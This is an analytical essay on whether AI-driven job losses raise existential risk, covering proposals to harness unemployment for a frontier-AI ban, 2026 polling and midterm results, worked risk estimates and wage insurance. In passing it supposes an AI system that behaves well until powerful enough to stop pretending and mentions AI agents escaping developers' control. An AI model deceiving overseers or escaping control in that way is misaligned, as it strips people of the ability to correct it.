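Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks researchers who predict a gradual catastrophe underestimate resistance. In August 2026 he criticised the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues because the feedback in both only makes things worse. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, which lets them replace more workers. In his view, people are onlookers in both scenarios, with nothing to slow the slide towards disaster, such as laid-off workers electing politicians who restrict automation.

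Which kind of feedback is stronger matters a great deal over time. If lobbying made each year's job losses 20 percent larger than the last, annual losses would be about six times as large after ten years. If protest made them 20 percent smaller each year, they would fall by almost 90 percent over the same period.

Jedlička also argues that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people may resist AI before it takes their jobs, or blame it for layoffs that had other causes. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect AI's development. The name plays on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. If predictions of that point alarmed enough people, their reaction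 could prevent it.

He cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters as evidence that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance. He also cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and, after almost five months, won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. He thinks many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers. But he also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a rival group.

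Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could defeat even a revolution. They also doubt that the state, the economy and culture would correct one another. So Jedlička overstates his case when he says that their scenario has no brakes, because they think the brakes exist but AI would wear them out.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Today's soldiers and police are human, and voters can still replace a government without fighting it. Resistance would therefore avoid the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe if it came in the next few years, but it might be hopeless once governments had automated their security forces. In their simplified wage model, pay rises for years before it collapses, so anger may come late, because people whose pay is rising seldom revolt. But Americans were already angry in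 2026, which fits Jedlička's view that people react to what they expect.

But resistance often fails. The British government, for example, defeated the Luddites with ordinary soldiers. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in power for decades, and that humanity may not be as lucky with AI as it has been with earlier technologies. He does not say when resistance would succeed. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people would become disempowered without resisting, but not a reason to expect them to win.

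### A plan to turn unemployment against AI

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred of the University of Oslo propose deliberately using unrest over automation, which they argue could win an international ban on research into frontier AI (the most powerful systems). The ban could be temporary, to give researchers time to make AI safe.

They are responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who worry that preventing small AI accidents could be a mistake. People may not support a ban until they have seen AI do harm, so safety work that prevents minor accidents might leave them complacent until a major one happens. The philosophers suggest letting accidents happen and using the public's alarm to win a ban.

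Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would make AI safer. Companies could describe a small accident as a bug they had fixed, and a very large one might come too late. There might also be no warning at all, because a dangerous AI system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Mass unemployment is much harder to explain away. It would also bring in unions, small businesses and other groups that now give little attention to AI safety.

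For the plan to work, several things have to happen:

1. AI displaces workers quickly, in many countries at about the same time.
2. The workers blame AI and organise.
3. They demand a ban on frontier research, and do not settle for protection of their own jobs.
4. Governments agree on the ban, including those of the countries that lead in AI, and enforce it.
5. All this happens before AI systems are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

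Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If jobs disappear slowly, workers may see their unemployment as a personal failure, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Job losses so far have been slow, since firms have mostly cut back on hiring beginners.

Workers may also have little reason to ask for a research ban. A law against replacing them with AI would protect their jobs while companies went on developing more powerful systems. Sterri and Skjelbred think such a law would be dangerous because investors could keep funding research while campaigning to overturn it. Once it was overturned, companies would release far more capable systems all at once, which could cause a sudden wave of unemployment and increase the risk of catastrophe. Campaigners for a research ban would therefore have to persuade workers to demand more than they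 need to protect their jobs.

An international ban would need the participation of China, where independent trade unions are illegal. According to Hindustan Times' *Apocalypse* editorial, China has urged its companies to adopt AI but not to lay off workers. If that works, the Chinese government could avoid much of the public anger over job losses and continue the research. Jedlička likewise expects China's tight control of its economy and media to let it manage AI's effects differently from the United States.

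Unemployment may also come too late for public anger to make AI safer. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies need enormous investments, and that investors will keep paying only if they see products that make money. Companies would therefore have to automate a lot of work before they could afford to build an AI system that threatens humanity. This is plausible, but investors also pay for profits they only expect, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that AI can get out of its developers' control before it has put many people out of work.

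The plan could also backfire in ways that closely resemble the four-link chain. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that skilled people who lost their jobs might become willing to use AI for mass violence. Authoritarian movements could gain power and make an international agreement harder to reach. Instability could raise the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that existential risk is 10 percent without unrest, 2 percent if unrest leads to a ban, and 13 percent if unrest fails to produce one. Unrest then lowers the average risk only if the chance of a ban is above about 27 percent. With a 20 percent chance of a ban, the average risk rises to 10.8 percent, and with a 40 percent chance it falls to 8.6 percent. Sterri and Skjelbred do not estimate any of these quantities.

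### Is it acceptable to rely on hardship?

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, have to support faster automation and oppose job protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income. They reason that workers "need to feel the pain" before they act, and that these policies would lessen it. They admit that this strategy is ethically dubious.

Sterri and Skjelbred defend their position by arguing that most people already accept automation as a permissible way of harming workers. Firms may replace staff with machines if they give proper notice, partly because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. They think allowing this is much better than allowing accidents that injure or kill people.

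However, a firm that buys a machine does not need its former workers to suffer. If they all found better jobs the next day, the firm would benefit just as much from the machine, but the campaign for a ban would lose its supporters. Many philosophers think it is harder to justify harming people as a means to an end than as a side effect. A ban would also prevent many of the long-run gains that are supposed to justify the automation, so supporters of the plan would have to rely on the lives it might save, a much less certain benefit.

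Campaigners could avoid most of these objections by helping the unemployed while demanding a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred fear that help would calm people down, but government payments did not prevent a political reaction in the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports. Withholding help, the cruellest part of the plan, may therefore be unnecessary.

Speeding up automation to provoke public anger might also be self-defeating. Workers would be unlikely to follow people who had helped put them out of work, so Sterri and Skjelbred imagine one group speeding up automation while another organises the workers. They acknowledge that the plan could collapse if the public found out about it.

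### What Americans think about AI and jobs

According to the *Apocalypse* editorial, seven in ten Americans think AI will make work harder to find, and nearly a third fear for their own jobs. The essay *Artificial Debates*, on the blog Artificial Futures, quotes a February 2026 poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe.

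Yet few people voted mainly because of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, placing it eleventh of sixteen issues, while the economy came first at 84 percent. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centres came tenth of eleven issues. It also cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1 percent of the electorate called them the most important issue. Even when NBC's exit poll asked about data centres directly, only 23 percent of voters called them crucial to their vote for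 Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

Opposition to data centres is broad. In the same exit poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new one in their community. Pew found that 61 percent of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8 percent liked such politicians. Even among people who planned to vote Republican, more than three times as many disliked these politicians as liked them.

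It is less clear that people oppose data centres because they fear for their jobs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced, along with rising energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". Lori Lodes, the president of the environmental group Climate Power, thought the issue was affordability. Each campaigns on the issue they think moved voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes polling from earlier in the year that traced the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources. Concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

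But attitudes to AI matter too. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. Data centres are among the few visible parts of the AI industry, and a town can refuse to have one, whereas people worried about losing their jobs to a chatbot have no similar way to block it.

### What the midterm elections showed

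Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says voters' anger about data centres helped them. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres.

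The Texas governor's race shows how politicians used public opposition to data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development. As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new data-centre permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a real one.

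In South Carolina, which Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024, Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline". Miller and colleagues report that a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the race. It was the AI super PACs' biggest bet of the general election, according to the title of Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

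Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect across Congress. It rated every member from 1, for an AI sceptic, to 5, for an AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. But Republicans in Congress lean towards supporting data centres, with an average score of 3.64 on that subject. If most of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too, the figure is weak evidence that support for AI affected the results. A fairer test would compare boosters with sceptics in equally competitive districts.

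Voters also had other reasons to punish Republicans, including prices, corruption and the war. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Abbott changed his position and still lost, perhaps because voters did not believe him or were angrier about something else. The elections are good evidence that opposing data centres is popular, weaker evidence that AI decided who won, and very little evidence of what voters think about extinction.

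Even so, politicians respond to what they believe won an election. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said afterwards that Democrats must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", which covers both unemployment and catastrophe. According to Mehr News Agency's report on the elections (2026), Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants a federal department to regulate AI and a ban on developing superintelligence. If the report is right, at least one winner wants a measure aimed directly at existential risk.

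### Fear for jobs and fear of AI itself

Safety incidents also put pressure on AI companies, and they seem to produce different demands than job losses do. The states' lawsuits against OpenAI and the European Union's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic both concern how companies test and control their models. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies, is also part of the response to safety incidents. Its signatories have leverage that displaced workers lack, because AI companies still need their work.

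So far, most of the pressure on dangerous research seems to have come from these incidents, while anger over jobs, electricity and prices has mainly affected where companies can build. The two can overlap, since a state's lawyers may pursue OpenAI more eagerly if they know that voters dislike AI. The exit polls cannot separate the motives because pollsters did not ask voters which harm they had in mind. Researchers could test this in an experiment by reminding some people of job losses and others of AI agents that escaped, then asking everyone which laws they wanted.

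People who fear extinction from AI have not always been allied with those who fear unemployment. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun recalls telling AI safety researchers in early 2025 that she was interested in jobs. One answer was that they did not worry much about short-term harms. Some of their organisations have since looked for unlikely partners to campaign for a pause. Sun warns that established groups also use AI to justify policies they already wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, presents it as a reason for public health insurance and a tax on billionaires.

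### Would angry voters get the right rules?

Sterri and Skjelbred point out that job protections can leave dangerous research unrestricted. The Hollywood writers' contract is a small example, since it protects writers from their studios but does not affect how an AI company trains or tests a model.

Data-centre bans have more effect on research, because companies train their models in data centres, but companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and that Elon Musk has again suggested putting data centres in space. Some local measures ban construction, but many are milder and only require approval or change zoning rules. Of the measures that passed, 21 were in a single state, Ohio.

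Moving takes time, though, and the industry wants to build quickly. Goldman Sachs expects data centres' share of America's peak electricity demand to double between 2025 and 2027, from 4.1 to 8.5 percent. If local opposition delayed many of these projects by a year or two, companies would have less computing power than planned and would have to choose between serving customers and training new models. A company that put training first could keep its most dangerous research on schedule. And if the new data centres went abroad, American officials might find it harder to inspect them.

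The effect of a tax on AI depends on what the government taxes. A company might spend $10 billion on computing for a new model and expect $13 billion in revenue from it, when a normal profit would be $1 billion. A 50 percent tax on the profit above normal would take $1 billion of the extra $2 billion, and the company would still go ahead. A 30 percent levy on computing would cost $3 billion and leave no profit, so the company would probably cancel the model. The *Apocalypse* editorial prefers taxes on unusually high profits because they do not hold the technology back. Someone who wanted to slow dangerous research would prefer the levy, although it would also make harmless uses of AI more expensive.

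Artificial Futures predicts that an opportunistic politician will build a professional movement around banning AI, because "ban it" is an easier message than careful regulation. The essay compares this to Prohibition, when the United States outlawed the sale of alcohol for thirteen years even though many people liked drinking.

Sterri and Skjelbred might welcome such a movement, since they want a ban on frontier research. A ban on training the largest models would be easier to enforce than Prohibition was, because giant data centres are hard to hide. But voters can tire of a ban, as they did of Prohibition. And if the movement opposed all AI research, it might stop scientists from working out how to make AI safe. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that workers would distinguish safety research from frontier research.

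The reaction to Chinese imports suggests that public anger over AI could come too late, as well as lead to bad policy. The *Apocalypse* editorial says that job losses from those imports helped to bring about the highest American tariffs since the 1930s. But Trump did not take office until 2017, years after most of the jobs had gone. If voters took as long to react to AI, the resulting rules might apply to systems that companies had replaced years earlier.

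### When anger helps and when it does harm

Public anger is most useful when someone has already drafted a good law. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the American drug industry in 1959, mainly because of its prices, and by 1962 his bill was in trouble. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. That year Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them, although it dropped most of Kefauver's measures on prices. Anger over job losses could similarly help to pass rules on testing advanced AI, provided supporters had already drafted those rules and unions agreed to back them.

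For public anger to make AI safer, politicians must also find it hard to satisfy people with gestures. An outside group checked whether Texas was still issuing permits, so voters could find out that it was. A promise to test AI models would be much harder to check if the tests were secret, so anger is more likely to strengthen oversight if the law makes companies publish the results or lets independent experts see them.

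Support from both parties would help new rules survive a change of government. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average views on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed mainly over data centres. This agreement may not last. Pew found that 54 percent of voters who favoured Democrats called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of those who favoured Republicans. If opposing AI became a mark of loyalty to one party, the other might dismantle the rules as soon as it won.

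Anger does the most harm when it is directed at the wrong people. Voters who blame immigrants for lost jobs may elect nationalist governments that refuse the international agreements a research ban needs. Violence against executives or data centres could discredit peaceful campaigners and give governments a reason to restrict protest. The experiments on trust in democracy also raised the possibility that some people will withdraw from politics.

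## Should job losses count as an existential risk factor?

Under Ord's definition, job losses are an existential risk factor if they make an existential catastrophe more likely overall. Almost any large social change would shift that probability slightly, so the size and direction of the shift matter more than whether there is one. Nobody has measured either, but a worked example can show which facts we would need to estimate them.

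### Calculating the contribution

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose AI has a 30 percent chance of causing an economic shock. The chance that institutions are weak is 20 percent without the shock and 40 percent with it. The chance of an existential catastrophe is 6 percent if institutions are weak and 4 percent if they are not.

1. If the shock does not happen, the risk is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.4%.
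2. If it does happen, the risk is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 4% = 4.8%.
3. Since the shock has a 30 percent chance, the overall risk is 0.3 × 4.8% + 0.7 × 4.4% = 4.52%.

The possibility of a shock therefore adds 0.12 percentage points, which is less than 3 percent of the total. For comparison, Ord guessed that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk.

There is a shorter way to get the same answer:

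contribution = chance of the shock × rise in the chance of weak institutions × rise in the chance of catastrophe

Here the product is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points. This shortcut works only if the shock affects the risk solely through institutions. The 4 and 6 percent figures must also describe worlds with equally capable AI. Otherwise the result would count danger from the technology itself as an effect of job losses.

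Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, but some of the guesses could be much further out than others:

| Change to the example | Shock's contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.12 |
| The shock is certain to happen | 0.40 |
| The shock always leaves institutions weak | 0.48 |
| Weak institutions raise the risk from 4% to 24% | 1.20 |
| Weak institutions raise the risk from 4% to 4.1% | 0.006 |

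The last two results differ by a factor of 200, and nobody can rule out either. The effect of weak institutions on the risk is therefore the most important input, and it has the least evidence. Studies of layoffs, votes and regulators' budgets can improve the other two estimates, but they do not show how much a good regulator would reduce the danger from advanced AI.

The example also leaves out backlash, which could lead to rules that lower the risk. In the example, a shock raises the risk by 0.4 percentage points, from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. If one shock in five led to rules that cut the risk by 3 points, the average cut would be 0.6 points. The risk after a shock would then be 4.2 percent and the overall risk 4.34 percent, lower than the 4.4 percent if no shock were possible. Job losses would then be an existential security factor, which EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines as something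 that makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

Bales accepts that a series of AI-driven crises might make people warier of an AI takeover, but he doubts that they would be safer overall, because the crises would also leave them less able to act on their fears. The effect on risk may also depend on how bad the shock is. Ord points out in *The Precipice* that a variable can raise existential risk over part of its range and lower it over another. Unemployment of 8 percent might frighten a government into regulating AI companies, while unemployment of 25 percent might leave it no time to do so.

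### Reasons to count them

An economic shock is more likely than most of the catastrophes that researchers worry about, because it only requires AI to replace people faster than they can find other work. Bales notes that unemployment could rise for a while even if AI eventually created as much work as it destroyed, because people need time to learn new tasks. By contrast, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century at one in ten, among his highest estimates for any source of risk.

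But likelihood is only one of the three inputs. Another recession is almost certain, for example, but humanity has survived every recession so far. The main advantage of a likely shock is that researchers can study similar past ones. There has been no AI takeover to study, but Autor and colleagues have measured how Chinese imports affected American elections.

A shock could also raise several risks at once, since a weak government would handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. Suppose the 2-point rise in the example covers only catastrophes involving AI, and weak institutions add one point for engineered pandemics and half a point for nuclear war. The total rise is then 3.5 points, and the shock's contribution grows from 0.12 to 0.21 points. Ord makes a similar case for worrying about great-power war. He thinks its indirect contribution to existential risk is larger than that of all natural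 risks combined, including asteroids and volcanoes.

A fair total would also subtract any reduction in risk that the shock caused. Ord lists global economic stagnation among the stressors that raise existential risk, but a poorer world might also develop dangerous technologies more slowly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help people deal with existential risks, and say their paper does not aim to work out the net effect. Their diagram of causal paths therefore does not show whether AI's present harms raise the risk overall.

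Another reason to count job losses as a risk factor is that researchers who treat social and existential harms separately may miss the connections between them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that people who study AI's present harms rarely, if ever, discuss existential threats, while much of the research on existential risk starts from AI systems that do not exist yet. Kasirzadeh, who wants to connect the two subjects, cites a 2023 CNN interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his own fears from the ethical concerns of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

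A labour economist might estimate how many people AI will put out of work, and an engineer might test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Neither would normally ask whether the agency that receives the test results could survive a budget crisis. This gap is a good reason to study the connection between economic shocks and existential risk, although it may turn out to be weak.

### Reasons not to

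One objection to counting job losses as an existential risk factor is that almost any social problem would also qualify, so the label wouldn't help anyone decide what to work on. Poverty, corruption and bad schools can all weaken institutions. One could even define a risk factor as large as all existential risk combined, such as humanity's failure to take existential risk seriously.

Estimating how much each factor adds to existential risk would solve much of this problem. Job losses would deserve special attention if they added about as much as great-power war. Nobody has shown that they do, so for now they are only a candidate risk factor.

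Some of the disagreement is about what "risk" means. Kasirzadeh points out that it can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A critic may therefore reject a claim about job losses because they read "risk" in a different sense from the one intended.

A different objection is that long chains of uncertain steps have small effects. In the example, a 30 percent chance of a shock adds only about an eighth of a percentage point to the risk. But a full estimate must also include the direct route through lost economic leverage.

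Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Bostrom's argument that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is extremely valuable because the potential loss is so large. With about 8 billion people alive, 0.12 percentage points of extinction risk corresponds to 9.6 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

This reply works only if one knows that job losses raise the risk. In the example with backlash, the shock lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points. The same multiplication then implies that the shock saves an average of 4.8 million lives, which would support Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal to let automation hurt people. High stakes make it more important to find out whether job losses raise or lower the risk, but they are not evidence either way.

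Critics can also say that mass unemployment is bad enough to justify action without any link to extinction. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s had a death rate 50 to 100 percent higher in the following year than they would otherwise have had. Governments set up unemployment insurance because losing a job is terrible for workers.

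Calling job losses an existential risk factor is useful only if it leads someone to act differently, which it might. For example, a finance minister who thought only about unemployment could cut the AI regulator's budget to help pay for benefits, while one who also worried about a catastrophe would look for the money elsewhere.

### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

Even someone who accepts that job losses are a risk factor may think other work deserves priority. In the example, preventing every AI-driven shock would lower the risk by 0.12 points. If better testing of AI models cut the total risk by a twentieth, it would lower it by 0.23 points, and would probably cost far less than keeping millions of people in work.

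Specialists do not seem to put job losses at the top of their lists either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It surveyed 272 experts on which three of 24 AI risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent), followed by the loss of a shared sense of reality and AI's dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent each).

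These answers are weak evidence that job losses deserve less work. No risk was a top concern for even 30% of the experts, so they were far from agreement. Concern is also an imperfect guide to severity, since overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Job losses could also worsen some of the leading concerns, especially the centralisation of power, so they could have a large indirect effect even if they rank low as a separate risk.

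The comparison also depends on people being able to move money and effort freely from one problem to the other. Governments will spend huge sums on the unemployed after a shock, whatever AI safety researchers advise. A foundation with $10 million could not prevent mass unemployment, but it could pay for research into how governments might respond without weakening their oversight of AI, which might be a very good use of the money. But an engineer who knows how to test AI models would probably do more good by continuing to test them.

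### Is there time for the chain to work?

Job losses can make a catastrophe more likely only if they happen early enough before it. If mass displacement begins in year *D* and takes *L* years to damage politics and regulation, the four-link chain can contribute only to a catastrophe that happens after year *D* + *L*. Past delays have varied widely. Hitler became chancellor less than four years after the Wall Street crash of 1929, but about fifteen years passed between China's entry into the World Trade Organization and Trump's first election victory.

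The case for counting job losses as a risk factor depends on timing. Jobs would have to disappear faster than society can adjust, and dangerous AI would have to arrive after the resulting political damage. If AI becomes dangerous before it has displaced many workers, job losses will not have weakened the institutions that face it. If AI develops slowly, workers can retrain and governments can adapt, so there may be no shock at all.

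Forecasts made in 2026 support both parts. They mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work:

- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. This is a company's goal for its own product, so it should not count as an independent forecast.
- In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.
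- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

Some of the difference comes from definitions. The institute set a very demanding standard, asking its forecasters when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

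If mass displacement began in 2030 and took five years to damage politics, it could not have contributed to a catastrophe in 2032, but institutions would have been weak for fifteen years before one in 2050. The longer forecasts therefore leave more time, possibly much more, for job losses to contribute to a catastrophe by damaging politics. AI that can replace many office workers, but cannot yet beat the best of them at everything, might be in use for a decade or longer before it meets the institute's definition, which would also give governments that time to adapt.

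Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it.

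If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the first and last links of the four-link chain, a sudden shock and an AI takeover, are both unlikely. But they also think that if AI is a normal technology, systemic problems such as inequality and labour disruption matter more than the catastrophes that other researchers fear. They want to protect fair labour markets as part of making society more resilient. Someone can therefore consider job losses among AI's most serious effects without counting them as an existential risk factor.

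Events in 2026 gave some support to both parts of the timing objection. The Hugging Face break-in came before any mass job losses, and most firms were slow to replace their staff with AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The danger might last for decades, whereas the objection assumes that it arrives at one moment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous AI appears at the start of 2032 and the risk is spread evenly over the next twenty years. Institutions that weakened at the start of 2035 would still face 17 of those years, or 85 percent of the risk, though they would face none of it if all the risk fell in the first two years. The timing objection is therefore strongest against people who expect a sudden takeover, and much weaker against those who expect a long period in which powerful AI needs careful supervision.

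Political damage may also start before the job losses do, if merely expecting them lowers trust in democracy or if AI shares crash first.

Bales avoids part of the objection by assuming a middle pace. In his model, AI changes society fast enough that people fail to adapt in time, but slowly enough that they can still respond with the help of AI tools and more flexible institutions. He adds that even a short period like this could matter, since later events might depend on how well people handled it. His argument is useful to anyone who thinks a middle pace is reasonably likely, but it gives no reason to expect one.

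### Does talk of one danger distract from the other?

Critics have complained for years that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Counting job losses as an existential risk factor raises the reverse worry, that people might focus so much on a familiar economic problem that they neglect the direct dangers of advanced AI.

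Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the original complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a preferred result.

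The headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were already much more worried about present harms. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes listed job loss among these harms, along with bias and misinformation. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

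The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that frightening headlines make people forget about ordinary problems. But people can be very worried about two things at once, while legislatures have limited time and research budgets have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

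Evidence of distraction inside institutions would have to show cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in several accounts of how talk of existential risk distracts people. For example, investment in AI and talk of extinction grew at about the same time, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk increased investment, this would not necessarily take attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible, for example when people discuss only imaginary future systems and play down what current ones do.

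In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk did not reduce participants' concern about present harms such as job losses. This gives some reason to think that fear for jobs may not reduce concern about extinction either. But participants were already much more worried about present harms, and a strong, familiar concern may be harder to displace than a weaker, more abstract one. The experiments also did not test how years of news about layoffs would affect concern about extinction.

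Talking about jobs might even help people who want to prevent extinction win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find little in the warnings that relates to their own lives. The paper argues that concern rises when messages are about closer harms, such as losing work or damage to mental health, and supports this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. But people persuaded by these messages may still ask only for job protections.

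Work on job losses is most likely to distract from work on existential risk where the same few specialists would have to do both. If an AI safety institute with 100 researchers moved 20 of them to labour economics, it would have a fifth fewer people to test models, even if the public remained just as worried about extinction. The institute could avoid this by using new money to hire economists, who would not otherwise have been testing models.

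## Which policies would keep job losses from raising the risk?

Most policies governments are considering address the economic shock, the first link in the four-link chain. They would help people get by while they look for work, and researchers have studied some of them for decades. There is much less evidence on how to protect regulators, or how to help people keep their power in an economy that no longer needs their work.

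### Softening the shock

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a job at lower pay. If someone who earned $44,000 accepts a job at $36,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays them $4,000 a year. The aim is to get people back to work quickly, because the longer applicants have been out of work, the warier employers become of them.

The US government offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for up to two years, and only if the new job paid no more than $50,000, according to Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024). Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after. Disability benefits also become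 easier to get at 50, so the researchers used similar workers whom the government had turned down for the programme to estimate that effect and subtract it.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared after four years. They earned about $18,000 more over those four years, not counting payments from the scheme. The scheme more than paid for itself, because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

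Schemes in Canada and Germany had weaker results, perhaps because of their rules. To qualify, Canadians had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and Germans had to apply before they started the new job. In the American programme, over 40 percent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks.

Hyman and colleagues caution that a much larger wage insurance scheme might work differently. If a thousand people are competing for a hundred jobs, paying them to search harder mostly changes who gets the jobs. Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates who have never been hired, because they have no previous wage to insure, and AI seems to be affecting beginners first. Workers may struggle to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. A bill in the New York State Senate would pay up to $10,000 over two years and would bar officials from rejecting a claim solely because the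 employer refused to document its use of AI.

Anthropic (2026) reports in its economic policy framework that traditional government retraining programmes have had uneven results, while shorter courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Anthropic sells the technology that may displace these workers, so it has an interest in showing that governments can cope. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that retraining and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on work and earnings. Retraining also requires someone to guess which skills will still be valuable when the course ends, and AI makes this harder.

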